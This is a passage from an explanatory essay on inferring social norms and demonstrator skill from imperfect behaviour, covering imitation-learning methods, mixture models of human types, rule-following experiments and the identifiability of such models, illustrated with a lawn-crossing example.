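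These simulations favoured ILEED, since the researchers generated the errors with the same random noise that the method assumes. Its results with people are better evidence, though less striking. Six operators of varying proficiency steered a robot arm to put a square nut on a rod. Averaged over seven combinations of operators, ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time, compared with 61.6% for the best competing method. On chess endgames, it ranked five groups of players in the right order of strength without seeing their ratings, although its estimates of their strength ranged only from 0.921 to 0.933.

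### Guessing who did it

People's mistakes are often less random than this. A driver who always brakes too late is making the same error over and over. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, therefore replace the random noise with a second policy, which the learner doesn't know in advance. In their method, LEOS-IL, the actions of demonstrator i follow the mixture

αᵢ × (good policy) + (1 − αᵢ) × (poor policy)

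Everyone uses the same two policies, and only the share αᵢ differs between people. Nobody tells the learner the shares or which actions were good.

The learner gets around this by training a classifier to guess which demonstrator produced each action. If one person uses the good policy far more often than another, then actions typical of that person are probably good. Let f(s, a) be the probability that an action came from the good policy, supposing that both policies supplied equally many actions. With nᵢ actions from demonstrator i, the classifier's guess is

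P(i | s, a) ∝ nᵢ [αᵢ f(s, a) + (1 − αᵢ)(1 − f(s, a))]

Suppose Ann's share is 0.9, Bob's is 0.1, and both provide the same number of actions. If the classifier gives a 74% probability that an action was Ann's, then f must be 0.8, since 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The method works only if demonstrators have different shares. If Ann and Bob had the same share, the bracket would be the same for both of them and the classifier's guess would not depend on f.

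The shares are unknown too, so the learner alternates:

1. Give each demonstrator a random share between 0.1 and 0.9.
2. Train f so that the formula predicts as well as possible who produced each action.
3. Label an action good if its f is above 0.5, and set each share to the fraction of that person's actions with this label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

This resembles the cruder version of EM that assigns each case outright to its most likely type. Sometimes the shares collapse to nearly the same value. The learner starts again from new random values whenever the variance of the shares is below 0.0005, so it would also reject a correct answer for a group of people who really were that similar.

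An agent then trains in a simulator, with a reward that rises with f. The learner keeps correcting f based on the agent's actions, and uses only the highest-scoring demonstrated actions as examples of good behaviour.

Pan and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, using a fully trained policy as the good policy and an early version of it as the poor one. Six demonstrators each provided 5,000 actions. When the true shares ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the average error in the estimated shares was below 0.004 for every robot, and in the four main tasks the method labelled more than 99.9% of actions correctly.

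When the shares ran only from 0.05 to 0.15, the estimates were too high. For a four-legged robot called Ant, the estimates ran from 0.148 to 0.246, although they still put the demonstrators in the right order. Depending on the robot, only 43% to 79% of the actions labelled good were in fact good. One likely reason is that f treats the two policies as equally common. An action that is twice as probable under the good policy gets an f of 0.67 and the label "good", but if only a tenth of all actions are good, the chance that this one is good is 18%. Setting the expected share of good actions to a tenth didn't help, because the method then labelled every action poor.

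The practice stage raised the share of correct "good" labels to between 88% and nearly 100%. Part of the improvement came from outside information, because the researchers used the true average share of good actions to set how many to keep. On Ant, keeping 20% of the actions instead of the correct 10% cut the final reward from 5,932 to 1,756. A learner with real demonstrators would have to guess that share, and Pan and colleagues' results suggest that it should guess low.

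The number of demonstrators affected the estimates for Ant as follows:

| Demonstrators | Average error, shares 0.1 to 0.9 | Average error, shares 0.05 to 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00096 | 0.140 |
| 4 | 0.00045 | 0.058 |
| 6 | 0.00027 | 0.097 |
| 8 | 0.00025 | 0.023 |

More demonstrators generally reduced the error, but with low shares it rose between four and six demonstrators. Each additional demonstrator also added 5,000 actions, so the improvement could come from having more demonstrators, more data or both. The agent's final reward showed no clear trend with the number of demonstrators, probably because the practice stage corrected many of the early errors.

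The method still needs a little human help. The formula gives the same guesses if every αᵢ becomes 1 − αᵢ and every f becomes 1 − f, so the data don't determine which policy is the good one. This is label switching, a general problem with mixture models. Pan and colleagues have an expert check five labelled actions, and the learner swaps all the labels if most of those five are wrong. Checking a single action worked about as well.

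### Careless errors scatter, selfish violations agree

Both methods are meant to detect people who fall short of a common standard. Selfish demonstrators may be very competent at pursuing other goals, and their violations form a different pattern.

Suppose a park has ten routes between two gates, and a norm forbids the quickest one. Two careless walkers who choose at random take the same route one time in ten. Two selfish walkers who each take the quickest route nine times in ten both take it 81% of the time. The same temptation is enough to make them agree, even if they have never met or copied each other. This difference in agreement is harder to see on the lawn, where there are only two options and careless walkers agree half the time.

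Selfish violations also become more common as the gain from breaking the rule rises. Take the earlier formula in which each type weighs the reward of a route against a cost for violations, and let every minute saved be worth 2.2. With a norm against crossing, the crossing probabilities are:

| Minutes saved | Compliant | Selfish | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
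| 2 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

A learner can separate the types better by watching people on lawns of different sizes than by watching a single lawn. Selfish and careless walkers behave alike when crossing saves no time, and compliant people give in and cross so often when it saves two minutes that they look careless.

ILEED doesn't model this pattern, since its random errors are equally likely whether or not they help the demonstrator. The poor policy in LEOS-IL could favour profitable violations, but all demonstrators share that one policy, so it would have to cover both selfish and careless behaviour.

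### When consistent violators look like experts

A method that measures skill by agreement can overrate people who make the same errors because they share a temptation. The agreement rates of A, B and C made A and B look like the experts. But the same rates would arise if C were always right, and A and B were both right on 49% of questions, both wrong on 33%, and split on the rest. A and B would then each be right 58% of the time. Two such people would agree on about 51% of questions if their errors were independent, but shared errors raise that to 82%.

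Language models that judge text provide a real example. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were logically related, and treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Dawid and Skene's method got 70.7% of the questions right, while a simple majority vote of the models got 72.0%. The method beat the majority vote on one of three other datasets, but on all four datasets it did much worse than it would have if the judges had been independent.

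On the lawn, ILEED's formula can make the same mistake when each walker is assigned the skill that best fits their walks. If the best policy is to keep to the path, the two habitual crossers must be choosing at random, and the likelihood of the five walkers' behaviour is 0.0023. If the best policy is to cross, the other three must be choosing at random, and the likelihood is 0.0020. Adding the sixth walker, who always crosses, favours crossing by nearly 7 to 1. The formula then gives the three habitual crossers perfect skill and treats the two people who never cross as careless. On the same walks, the mixture with a selfish type favoured the norm by 84,000 to 1.

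Strong temptation makes this worse, because selfish walkers commit the most tempting violations most consistently and so look the most skilled. Suppose ten compliant walkers and one selfish walker use the lawn where crossing saves two minutes. With enough walks, the formula would put the selfish walker's skill at about 0.98 and everybody else's at about 0. A learner that copied the best policy would then cross the grass every time, although ten of the eleven people respond to the norm.

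These calculations let skill on the lawn differ from skill elsewhere. Beliaev and colleagues often gave each demonstrator one skill level across all states, and the method then makes a different mistake. If selfish and compliant walkers behave equally well off the lawn, it will rate both groups as highly skilled. Its policy on the lawn will then be close to their average behaviour, which for the six walkers is crossing on 10 of 18 walks.

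Beliaev and colleagues acknowledge that their model of poor behaviour is simple and suggest that future work consider other kinds. Pan and colleagues' test with shares of 0.05 to 0.15 shows how ILEED copes with consistent errors, since 90% of the actions came from a single poor policy. The average rewards were:

| Robot | Poor policy | ILEED | LEOS-IL | Good policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,266 | 1,377 | 5,932 | 6,766 |
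| HalfCheetah | 4,030 | 3,768 | 7,335 | 15,948 |
| Swimmer | 42 | 34 | 195 | 340 |
| Walker2d | 554 | 605 | 2,962 | 5,639 |

ILEED ended up close to the poor policy on all four robots, as would be expected if it treated the consistent majority as the experts. The comparison with LEOS-IL isn't entirely fair, because ILEED learned only from recordings while the LEOS-IL agent could also practise. ILEED did better at some points during training, and on Swimmer its best version beat LEOS-IL's final average, but identifying that version required the true reward. Still, ILEED scored about the same as plain copying, so its estimates of skill added little here.

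LEOS-IL avoids this mistake because it doesn't assume that errors are random or that good actions are in the majority. But Pan and colleagues' poor policy was a clumsy attempt at the same goal as the good one, so their test doesn't show how the method would handle people with a different goal. With all three types on the lawn, LEOS-IL could take "keep to the path" and "cross" as its two policies. A careless walker would then look like someone who follows the norm half the time and breaks it on purpose the other half. In the park with ten routes, most of the careless walkers' choices would fit neither policy.

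The expert's check also reveals more when the subject is a norm, because to identify the good policy, the newcomer would have to ask somebody whether crossing is allowed. With only one lawn, that answer leaves nothing else to learn. The method is more useful when there are many rules and the same people tend to break them, because one answer could then label thousands of actions.

Research on deliberate sabotage faces the same limit. Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, consider online workers who may coordinate their wrong answers. Honest workers with independent errors produce a recognisable pattern of agreement rates, which the method uses to split the workers into two groups. To tell which group is honest, it needs either one worker known to be honest or the assumption that most workers are. The six walkers are evenly split, so they have no majority.

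Once it has identified the saboteurs, the method combines their answers into a single vote, which stops a large group of them from outvoting the others. This would also work for selfish walkers, since ten people with the same motive provide little more evidence than one.

Measuring how much errors overlap doesn't remove the need for trusted information. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) distinguishes mistakes that most judges share from mistakes confined to a smaller group. When a smaller group fails together, the average correlation between judges' errors can fall even as majority decisions get worse. The paper recommends discounting agreement among similar judges when most share the mistake, and counting support from outside the vulnerable group when the mistake is confined to that group. It uses a small set of trusted examples to choose which rule to apply.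 On eight outside datasets, with 100 labelled examples each, the procedure chose an ordinary majority vote every time, so the special rules have not yet been shown to help outside the tests designed for them.

The newcomer could use a second lawn with a "keep off" sign as a trusted example. Anyone who regularly crosses that lawn is probably selfish or careless, so their crossings on the unmarked lawn would be weak evidence that crossing it is allowed. This works only if people who ignore one norm tend to ignore others.

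## Do people really fall into such types?

Experiments partly support the idea that people fall into a few types. About three groups describe much of the variation in how people treat each other, and in one study about three quarters of participants were in the same group three months later. But the groups and their sizes depend on the stakes, what other people are doing and the options researchers offer. Many people also follow a rule only if enough others do, so they look compliant in one crowd and selfish in another.

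### Waiting at a red light

The most direct evidence on rule-following comes from Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*. They ran experiments with 14,034 people, mostly American workers on the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the basic task, a participant moves a circle across a screen to a red traffic light and then on to a finishing line. The participant starts with 20 money units, worth one dollar, and loses one unit every second. The light turns green after 12 seconds. Participants read in the instructions that moving as fast as possible earns the most money, but that the rule is to wait for the green light.

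Participants had no obvious reason to obey. They were alone and anonymous, jumping the light harmed nobody, and there was no penalty. Following the rule cost them, on average, nearly half of what they could have earned. Yet 55% to 70% waited, depending on the version of the experiment. About 60% still waited in an abstract version with no traffic light, so habits from real roads can't explain most of the result.

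Even this pointless rule created social expectations. Among people who had not done the task, about 90% thought most others would consider breaking the rule inappropriate. Their median guess was that 60% of participants would wait, which was about right.

Waiting once doesn't show why somebody waits. Gächter and colleagues therefore asked 159 people whether they would follow the rule at each of five levels of conformity by others, from 0–20% to 81–100%. They asked another 158 people the same question about how many others would disapprove of a violation. The answers fell into four patterns:

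| Pattern | As more others conform | As more others disapprove |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows | 20% | 19% |
| Never follows | 34% | 29% |
| Follows above a threshold | 31% | 30% |
| No consistent pattern | 15% | 22% |

The people who always follow resemble the compliant type, and those who never follow resemble the selfish type. But nearly a third of people are conditional followers, who fit neither type.

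Some of the people with no consistent pattern may be careless. Someone who tossed a coin at each of the five levels would produce an inconsistent pattern 26 times out of 32 and a threshold pattern 4 times out of 32. If all of the 15% with inconsistent patterns were tossing coins, coin-tossers would make up about 18% of the group but would account for only about 2 of the 31 percentage points of threshold followers. Carelessness therefore can't explain most conditional rule-following.

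### One visible violator

Gächter and colleagues also tested how seeing others break the rule affects people. Participants did the task a second time, either alone or while watching replays of one to six earlier participants. Of those who did it alone, 77% followed the rule. Seeing only rule-followers made little difference. In groups of two or more, a single visible violator lowered conformity by about eight points, and when all six peers broke the rule, conformity fell to 55%. Participants who had seen more violations were also more likely to break the rule in a third round, when they were alone again.

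Seeing others break the rule changed people's view of the norm as well as their behaviour. After watching six violators, 42% of a separate group rated breaking the rule as at least somewhat appropriate, although nearly everyone still approved of following it. A few walkers who habitually cross the lawn could therefore lead others to cross it too, but the mixture likelihood treats each walker's choices as independent of everyone else's.

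The peer experiment also casts doubt on the exact shares in the table, because it suggests that the share of people who "never follow" a rule depends a good deal on how researchers measure it. Only 28.5% of people chose to follow the rule when asked to imagine that at most a fifth of others would, but 55% followed it when there were six real violators on the screen. One reason for the gap may be that the imagined scenarios spelled out the exact payoffs, which made the cost of waiting obvious. But even among participants who had answered questions about the payoffs beforehand, at least 40% followed the rule whatever their peers did.

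### When carelessness looks like compliance

Before the first round, some participants had to answer two control questions about how much they would earn by following or breaking the rule. Of these participants, 57.8% waited for the green light, compared with 70.0% of those who weren't asked the questions.

Some people in the second group probably waited because they hadn't noticed that waiting cost them money. They look compliant, but a little more attention would have changed their behaviour. Besides carelessness, the 12-point gap may also reflect attentive people who were tempted to break the rule when the questions reminded them of the money.

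The careless walkers in the lawn example choose at random, so they cross half the time. At the traffic light, inattentive people seem more likely to do the obvious thing. A model in which careless people act at random would classify many of them as compliant. Where the obvious thing is to break the rule, the same inattention would look selfish.

### What happens when the stakes change

In a final set of experiments, Gächter and colleagues gave people more reasons to wait. First, a violation cancelled a one-dollar donation to the Red Cross. Then violators also risked losing everything they had earned in the task, with a probability of either 10% or 90%. Other participants said what they would do at each level of conformity or disapproval, so the researchers could estimate how many people would follow the rule regardless:

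| Consequences of a violation | Followed the rule | Would follow regardless of others |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 26% |
| Lost donation | 61% | 39% |
| Lost donation, 10% risk of penalty | 62% | 41% |
| Lost donation, 90% risk of penalty | 78% | 57% |

The share of participants who look unconditionally compliant more than doubles from the first row to the last. If compliance were a fixed trait of some people, that share should have stayed about the same. But each participant faced only one set of consequences, so the experiment can't show which individuals would have changed their behaviour.

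Some evidence suggests that individuals are consistent when the situation stays the same. Gächter and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same people did a different rule-following task twice, a month apart. The overall rates of rule-following were 60.8% and 62.2%, and individuals' tendency to follow the rule was stable. Age, sex and personality scores are poor predictors of who will follow the rule at the traffic light, so a learner would have to infer people's types from their behaviour.

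These experiments make it plausible that many people outside the laboratory follow rules that nobody enforces, but they are weaker evidence of how many do. Participants had at most a dollar or so at stake, and following the rule took patience, which some people lack for reasons unrelated to norms. Most importantly, the experimenter told participants the rule, whereas a newcomer to the lawn must work it out by watching others. People may be more willing to follow a stated rule than an unwritten one.

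### Three kinds of generosity

Economists have fitted mixture models to people's choices for years, mostly to study how much people care about each other's earnings. In *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018) studied 174 students in Zurich who attended two sessions three months apart. In each session, a student made 117 choices between two ways of dividing money with an anonymous partner. In 39 of them, the partner had done nothing beforehand. In the other 78, the student chose how to respond if the partner had first done something kind or unkind.

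The model assumes that a student values each option as

(1 − w) × own payoff + w × partner's payoff

The weight w can depend on whether the student is ahead of or behind the partner, and it can change after a kind or unkind act. The student is more likely to choose an option with a higher value, but not certain to. Each type has its own weights and level of randomness. The researchers used a form of EM to estimate these together with the size of each type, and did not decide in advance what the types would be like.

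Three types emerged:

| Type | Share in February | Share in May | Stayed in the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | 40.5% | 35.6% | 74% |
| Moderately altruistic | 47.4% | 54.4% | 84% |
| Behindness averse | 12.1% | 10.0% | 47% |

Strong altruists would pay about 86 cents to give the partner an extra dollar when they were ahead and 19 cents when they were behind. Moderate altruists would pay 15 cents and 7 cents. The behindness-averse students wouldn't pay to help, but they would pay to make the partner poorer when they were behind. The paper reports that they would pay 78 cents for each dollar taken away, but its formula and estimated weight of −0.437 imply about 30 cents.

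None of the three types was purely selfish. Bruhin and colleagues used simulated data to check that their method would have found such a type if one existed. They suggest that earlier studies, which found that around half of people were selfish, had mislabelled moderate altruists. Someone who would give up 15 cents so that another person gets a dollar looks purely selfish in an experiment where doing so costs 50 cents.

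The same could be true of norms. A walker who always crosses the grass to save a minute might keep off it if the detour took two seconds. If so, even habitual violators provide evidence about the norm when obeying it is easy enough.

The study couldn't have found a careless type of any size, because the researchers excluded the most obvious candidates, the 14 of 174 students (8%) who kept changing their minds as the price of helping or hurting the partner rose. The three main types look much the same with those students included.

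### How stable were the types?

Within each session, the model assigned almost every student to one type with a probability close to 1. Three months later, 39 of the remaining 160 students had changed type. The other 76% kept their type, compared with the 41% expected by chance if the two sessions were unrelated, so the types capture something lasting. But a probability near 1 in February did not reliably predict a student's type in May. The behindness-averse type was the least stable, with more than half of its members leaving.

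Bruhin and colleagues then used the types to predict behaviour in new games. In one, a partner could trust the student with money, and the student could share the proceeds or keep everything. Personality, cognitive ability and background explained 6% of the variation in students' behaviour. Adding predictions based on their types raised this to 35%. Predictions based on separate estimates for each student did no better, at 34%, although they used 640 preference parameters instead of 12. In games where students could reward or punish a partner, the figures were 27% for types and 25% for individual estimates.

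Some of the predictions were wrong. According to the model, behindness-averse students should have repaid trust only by mistake, but they did so about as often as the moderate altruists. Neither altruistic type should have punished an unfair partner, but both did. Bruhin and colleagues suspect that kindness and unfairness were more obvious in the new games. The types therefore transferred only partly from one game to another, even within a single session.

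Applying these types to norms in everyday life would be more speculative. The participants were all students, they made anonymous choices about small sums, and they had no rule to follow. The study shows that people differ in a fairly lasting way in their concern for others, which may be one reason why people comply with norms. It doesn't show that strong altruists are the people who follow everyday rules, such as keeping off the grass.

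### Do the same types appear in the wider population?

Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023), in *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences*, looked for types in a sample of 1,731 people broadly representative of French- and German-speaking Switzerland. Each person made 12 main choices, each among seven ways to divide money with a stranger. Some choices let them pay to raise the stranger's payoff, and others let them pay to lower it.

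The researchers used DP-means, a simpler relative of the Dirichlet process mixtures described earlier. It treats each person's 12 choices as a point in space and begins with a single cluster. Anyone further than a chosen distance from every cluster's centre starts a new cluster. The method then recalculates the centres and repeats until nobody changes cluster. It needs no formula for what people want, but the researchers have to choose the distance, which determines how many clusters appear.

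With three clusters, the results had a clear interpretation. Inequality-averse people usually equalised payoffs, even if that meant making the stranger poorer. Altruistic people would pay to help the stranger but not to harm them. Predominantly selfish people mostly took as much as they could. Their shares were:

| Sample | Inequality averse | Altruistic | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 467 people in 2017 | 48% | 42% | 10% |
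| The same 467 in 2020 | 45% | 39% | 16% |
| 348 others in 2017 | 54% | 30% | 17% |
| 916 others in 2020 | 46% | 30% | 24% |

The same three types appeared in every sample, which is reassuring. But similar overall shares don't show that individuals stayed in their types. Among the 467 people surveyed twice, the selfish group grew from 46 to 75, so at least 29 people changed type. Many more could have switched if moves in opposite directions cancelled out.

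These types also differ from those in the student study, which found neither a selfish type nor an inequality-averse one, while here there is a selfish type and a large inequality-averse one. This may be partly because students differ from other people and partly because the two studies offered different choices. All 12 choices in the Swiss survey included an equal split, but the students were never offered one. Bruhin and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 71% of people proposed an equal split of 10 each when the alternative was 17 for themselves and 3 for the other person. When the equal split was replaced with 9 for themselves and 11 for the other, only 33% chose the new option. Adding or removing a single option could therefore make a whole type appear or disappear.

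Fehr and colleagues' types again predicted choices well when tested on new problems in which an equal split was unavailable. Each problem had seven options, so guessing would be right 14% of the time. Depending on the sample, a model with three types predicted a person's exact choice 67% to 73% of the time, compared with 68% to 70% for separate estimates for each person and 49% to 65% for a model that treated everyone alike.

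This study is a better guide to the general population than a study of only students, at least for Switzerland. But it still measures what people do in private with small sums, on a screen that lays out every consequence. People may follow norms in public because they worry about their reputation or being scolded, and neither worry was present here.

### Selling a bad product

Choosing whether to cheat a customer is closer to choosing whether to break a norm. In *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation*, Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2024) gave 453 participants in Toulouse a series of decisions in which they could gain money at another person's expense. The instructions described some decisions as selling a defective good to a buyer and used neutral labels for others with the same payoffs.

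The market wording made people choose the selfish option more often, in 9.0 of 20 decisions on average, compared with 7.1 under the neutral wording. The researchers also varied whether they reminded participants that they had been just as likely to end up as the buyer. Among people who made decisions both with and without this reminder, it reduced selfish choices by 15 percentage points under the neutral wording and 19 points under the market wording.

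To explain these choices, the model gives each person two motives. One is a dislike of being further ahead of the other person, with strength β. The other is a moral concern, with strength κ, about what would happen to them if the roles were reversed and the other person made the same choice. Suppose that selling would earn the seller G and cost the buyer L. Somebody who has seen the reminder sells, apart from random variation, if

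G − κL ≥ β(G + L)

Without the reminder, the model assumes that people don't think about the roles being reversed, so it leaves out κL.

Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe fitted a mixture of two types. Under the neutral wording, 55% of people had a β of 0.33 and a κ of 0.12. The other 45% had a β statistically indistinguishable from zero and a κ of 0.34. The types were similar under the market wording, with shares of 56% and 44%.

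If a sale earns the seller 10 and costs the buyer 90, people of the first type refuse to sell with or without the reminder, because their dislike of getting further ahead (0.33 × 100 = 33) outweighs the gain. People of the second type, if we take their β as zero, sell without the reminder but refuse with it, because their moral concern (0.34 × 90 ≈ 31) then outweighs the gain. An observer could therefore label the same person selfish or considerate, depending on whether the instructions included the one-sentence reminder.

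The main estimates of these shares include only the 98 people in the neutral group and 100 in the market group who changed at least one decision after the reminder. This leaves out about a tenth of each group, including anyone who always sold. The researchers did not report a model with more than two types. Real buyers can complain, return a product or go elsewhere, while the buyers in this experiment had no say, so the results are most relevant to sales where customers can't protect themselves.

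### A few types or a continuum?

This evidence could mean that people belong to a few stable types. It could also mean that people vary continuously in how much they care about rules and other people, and that researchers divide this continuum into groups. A mixture model can produce tidy results in either case.

For example, suppose that walkers' crossing rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so there are no types. A newcomer watches each walker for 100 walks and uses a model with two equally common types, with crossing rates of 0.25 and 0.75. The model will assign about 95% of walkers to one of the types with more than 99% certainty. Even for someone who crosses on 60 of the 100 walks, the model's odds in favor of the 0.75 type are 3²⁰ to 1, about 3.5 billion to 1. The near-certain assignments in the student study are therefore only weak evidence that its types are real.

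Accurate predictions don't prove that the types are real either. If the newcomer watches a large number of these walkers for only three walks each, EM will find two types with crossing rates of about 0.21 and 0.79. This model fits the data perfectly. Its estimate of a walker's true crossing rate is typically off by 0.19, compared with 0.24 if the newcomer uses the share of walks on which that walker crossed. The two-type model does better because three walks provide little information about one person, and grouping people averages out some of the noise.

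Bruhin and colleagues had 117 choices from each student, which should have made their individual estimates less noisy. Three types still predicted just as well as those estimates, which is some evidence that the types are real. But combining both kinds of estimate improved the predictions slightly, which suggests that people of the same type also really differ.

Perhaps the best evidence for distinct types is visible without a mixture model. When Fehr and colleagues plotted each person's most common choices, they saw three separate clumps instead of an even spread. But an equal split is an obvious choice, so people with different underlying preferences may all pick it.

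The results on rule-following fit a continuum more naturally than distinct types. If people differ in how much they must gain before they break a rule, more of them should seem unconditionally compliant as breaking it becomes less worthwhile, as happened at the traffic light. But a stable type could also be a way of responding to circumstances. Someone who follows a rule whenever at least half of the others do, and never otherwise, is consistent even though their behaviour changes with the crowd.

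To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need to observe the same people under different stakes and in different company, then repeat the test months later. None of these four studies did that for rule-following. A few types are a reasonable way to summarise how people behave in one setting, but the mixing weights may not carry over to another. A lawn where crossing saves a minute and nobody minds may have far more habitual crossers than one where the short cut damages somebody's flowers, even if the same people use both.

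## What data are needed to tell the types apart?

Even if people fall into a few types, watching them may not be enough to recover the types. Statisticians call a model identifiable if unlimited data would single out one setting of its parameters. A mixture model of a norm can fail to be identifiable in several ways. The newcomer cannot answer some questions however many walks they watch, and can answer others only after watching the same people several times, which can take anywhere from three walks to thousands.

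### Which group follows the norm?

In EM's best fit to the five walkers, 60% of people crossed the grass on about 11% of their walks and the other 40% always crossed. Because of the label switching described earlier, the fit would be just as good if the names "compliant" and "selfish" were swapped, and data from more walkers can't show which naming is right.

Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2008), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, point out that recovering the groups without their names is largely enough for practical use. But a norm learner has to know which group is compliant, because it will copy that group. Suppose that only wheelchair users may use the path, and everyone else should cross the grass. The split into groups is the same, but the two people who always cross are now the compliant ones, and the newcomer should cross the grass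 too.

Crossing the lawn saves a minute, so a selfish group would have no reason to keep to the path. Knowing which route is more convenient is therefore enough to tell that the people on the path aren't the selfish group. This argument doesn't work on an escalator where most people stand on the right and a few on the left, because neither side is more convenient.

A learner can build this kind of knowledge in as a restriction. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) does this for a language model that judges each item several times. If the error rates for truly positive and truly negative items are 0.1 and 0.2, swapping the two groups turns the rates into 0.8 and 0.9. Requiring the two rates to add up to less than 1 rules out the swapped labelling. In the lawn example, the learner would require the compliant type to cross less often than the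 selfish one. If that requirement is wrong, the learner gets the norm backwards, and the data on walks can't correct the mistake. Checking a few examples with someone who knows the rule, as in the method of Pan and colleagues, also shows which labelling is right.

Researchers who test a learner on simulated people have a related problem, because the learner's first type may be the simulation's second. Snoswell and colleagues pair the learned rewards with the true ones in the way that minimizes the total error. If the learned and true types differ in number or share, they split a learned type among several true ones. This is a fair way to score how well a learner has recovered the rewards, but a learner could score perfectly even if it can't identify which type to copy.

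### A norm or a taste?

A newcomer who knows what is convenient may still be unable to tell whether there is a norm. As the earlier example showed, crossing rates can be the same whether half of all walkers follow a norm or there is no norm and half of them like the long way round. The Bayes factor between these two explanations is then 1, however many walks the newcomer watches.

The posterior odds therefore equal the prior odds. If the newcomer considers only these two explanations and initially thinks a norm is four times as likely as such a widespread taste, the probability of a norm stays at 80% however many walks follow.

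The ratio of 167,000 to 1 in favour of the norm, from the five walkers, therefore shows only that people have different habits. Whether a norm explains the habit of keeping off the grass depends on how plausible the newcomer finds the alternative explanation, which is a judgement about people and lawns in general.

### What can break the tie?

A reprimand can distinguish a norm from a personal taste, because people seldom scold strangers for having different tastes. In the earlier example, where a fifth of violations draw a reprimand, one reprimand among the five walkers' seven crossings favoured the norm by about 5 to 1. Seven crossings without a reprimand would count against it by about 5 to 1.

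Labelled cases can also help, but only if the labels concern the reason for the behaviour. Telling the newcomer that the first two walkers belong to the group that keeps off the grass adds nothing, since their walks already show it. Suppose instead that the newcomer sees one of them at a second lawn, which everyone knows is open to all. Someone who was complying with a norm on the first lawn will cross the second nine times in ten, while someone who likes the long way round will cross it one time in ten. A single crossing there therefore favours a norm on the first lawn by about 9 to 1, which is stronger evidence than a million walks on the first lawn could provide. Asking the walkers would also work, to the extent that they know their reasons and answer honestly.

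Changing the cost of complying breaks some ties but not others. In the earlier formula, saving a minute is worth 2.2 and breaking the norm costs a compliant person 4.4. Two people without a norm could behave the same way when the detour takes a minute. One enjoys walking, so that each extra minute is worth 2.2 to them. The other finds stepping on grass unpleasant, at a cost of 4.4. Their crossing probabilities are:

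| Length of the detour | Complies with a norm | Enjoys the extra walk | Dislikes stepping on grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 minutes | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

A longer detour makes complying harder but more enjoyable for anyone who likes walking. Among people who keep off the short lawn, someone who was complying is about 41 times as likely to cross the long one as someone who enjoys the walk. But a dislike of grass has exactly the same effect as the penalty for breaking a norm, whatever the length of the detour. To separate those two, the newcomer would need to see what people do at the open lawn, where only the dislike would still apply.

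The newcomer can also check whether the same pattern appears among people who want different things. Joggers, parents with prams and office workers late for a meeting have little reason to share a taste for the path. Suppose each group has a 10% chance, without a norm, of containing enough path-lovers to look like a group in which half comply. Finding the pattern in one group then favours the norm by 10 to 1, and finding it in all three favours it by 1,000 to 1. This assumes the groups' tastes are independent. If the grass is muddy, everyone has the same reason to avoid it, and the second and third groups add almost no evidence.

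### Why one walk each is not enough

Suppose the newcomer has concluded that there is a norm and now wants to know how many people follow it. A camera records 1,000 people on one walk each, and 500 of them cross. Half the people might cross one time in ten and the other half nine times in ten. Everyone might cross half the time, or half might always cross and the rest never. All three populations would be expected to produce 500 crossings, so one walk each reveals only the average crossing rate. Gordon, Jahn and colleagues (2024), in *Identification of Mixtures of Discrete Product Distributions*, give a similar example, in which rates of 3/4 and 1/4 look the same as rates of 1 and 0.

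A second walk rules out the coin-tossers. Under the 0.1 and 0.9 rates, 41% of people cross both times, compared with 25% if everyone tosses a coin. But it still doesn't pin down the types. If 60% of people crossed at a rate of 0.17 and 40% at a rate of 0.99, then 41% would also cross twice, 41% would never cross and 18% would cross once, exactly as before. The newcomer couldn't tell whether half of the population complies or 60% does. Only a third walk separates the two populations:

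| Crossings in three walks | Half at 0.1, half at 0.9 | 60% at 0.17, 40% at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.5% | 33.9% |
| 1 | 13.5% | 21.3% |
| 2 | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| 3 | 36.5% | 39.1% |

Three walks work because they provide three averages, one for each unknown. Let m₁ be the share of all walks that are crossings. Let m₂ be the share of pairs of walks by the same person in which both are crossings, and m₃ the same for sets of three. If the two types cross at rates p and q, then

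m₂ = (p + q) m₁ − pq

m₃ = (p + q) m₂ − pq m₁

In the population with rates of 0.1 and 0.9, the averages are 0.5, 0.41 and 0.365. The equations give p + q = 1 and pq = 0.09, so the rates must be 0.1 and 0.9. The overall average then gives the shares. Blischke (1962) constructed estimators from such averages in *Moment Estimators for the Parameters of a Mixture of Two Binomial Distributions*.

With only five walkers, the same equations give crossing rates of 0.14 and 1.03, and the second is impossible because a rate can't exceed 1. Identifiability concerns what we could learn from data on an unlimited number of people, and we may learn much less from five.

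To tell K types apart, the newcomer needs at least 2K − 1 walks from each person. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) gives a counting argument for this. Someone who takes N walks can cross anywhere from 0 to N times, and the frequencies of those outcomes provide N independent numbers. The unknowns are K crossing rates and K − 1 shares, which makes 2K − 1 in total. *Identifiability of Finite Mixtures* (Teicher, 1963) showed that 2K − 1 walks are also enough, according to *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* (2022). The newcomer must know which walks belong to the same person, but not who that person is.

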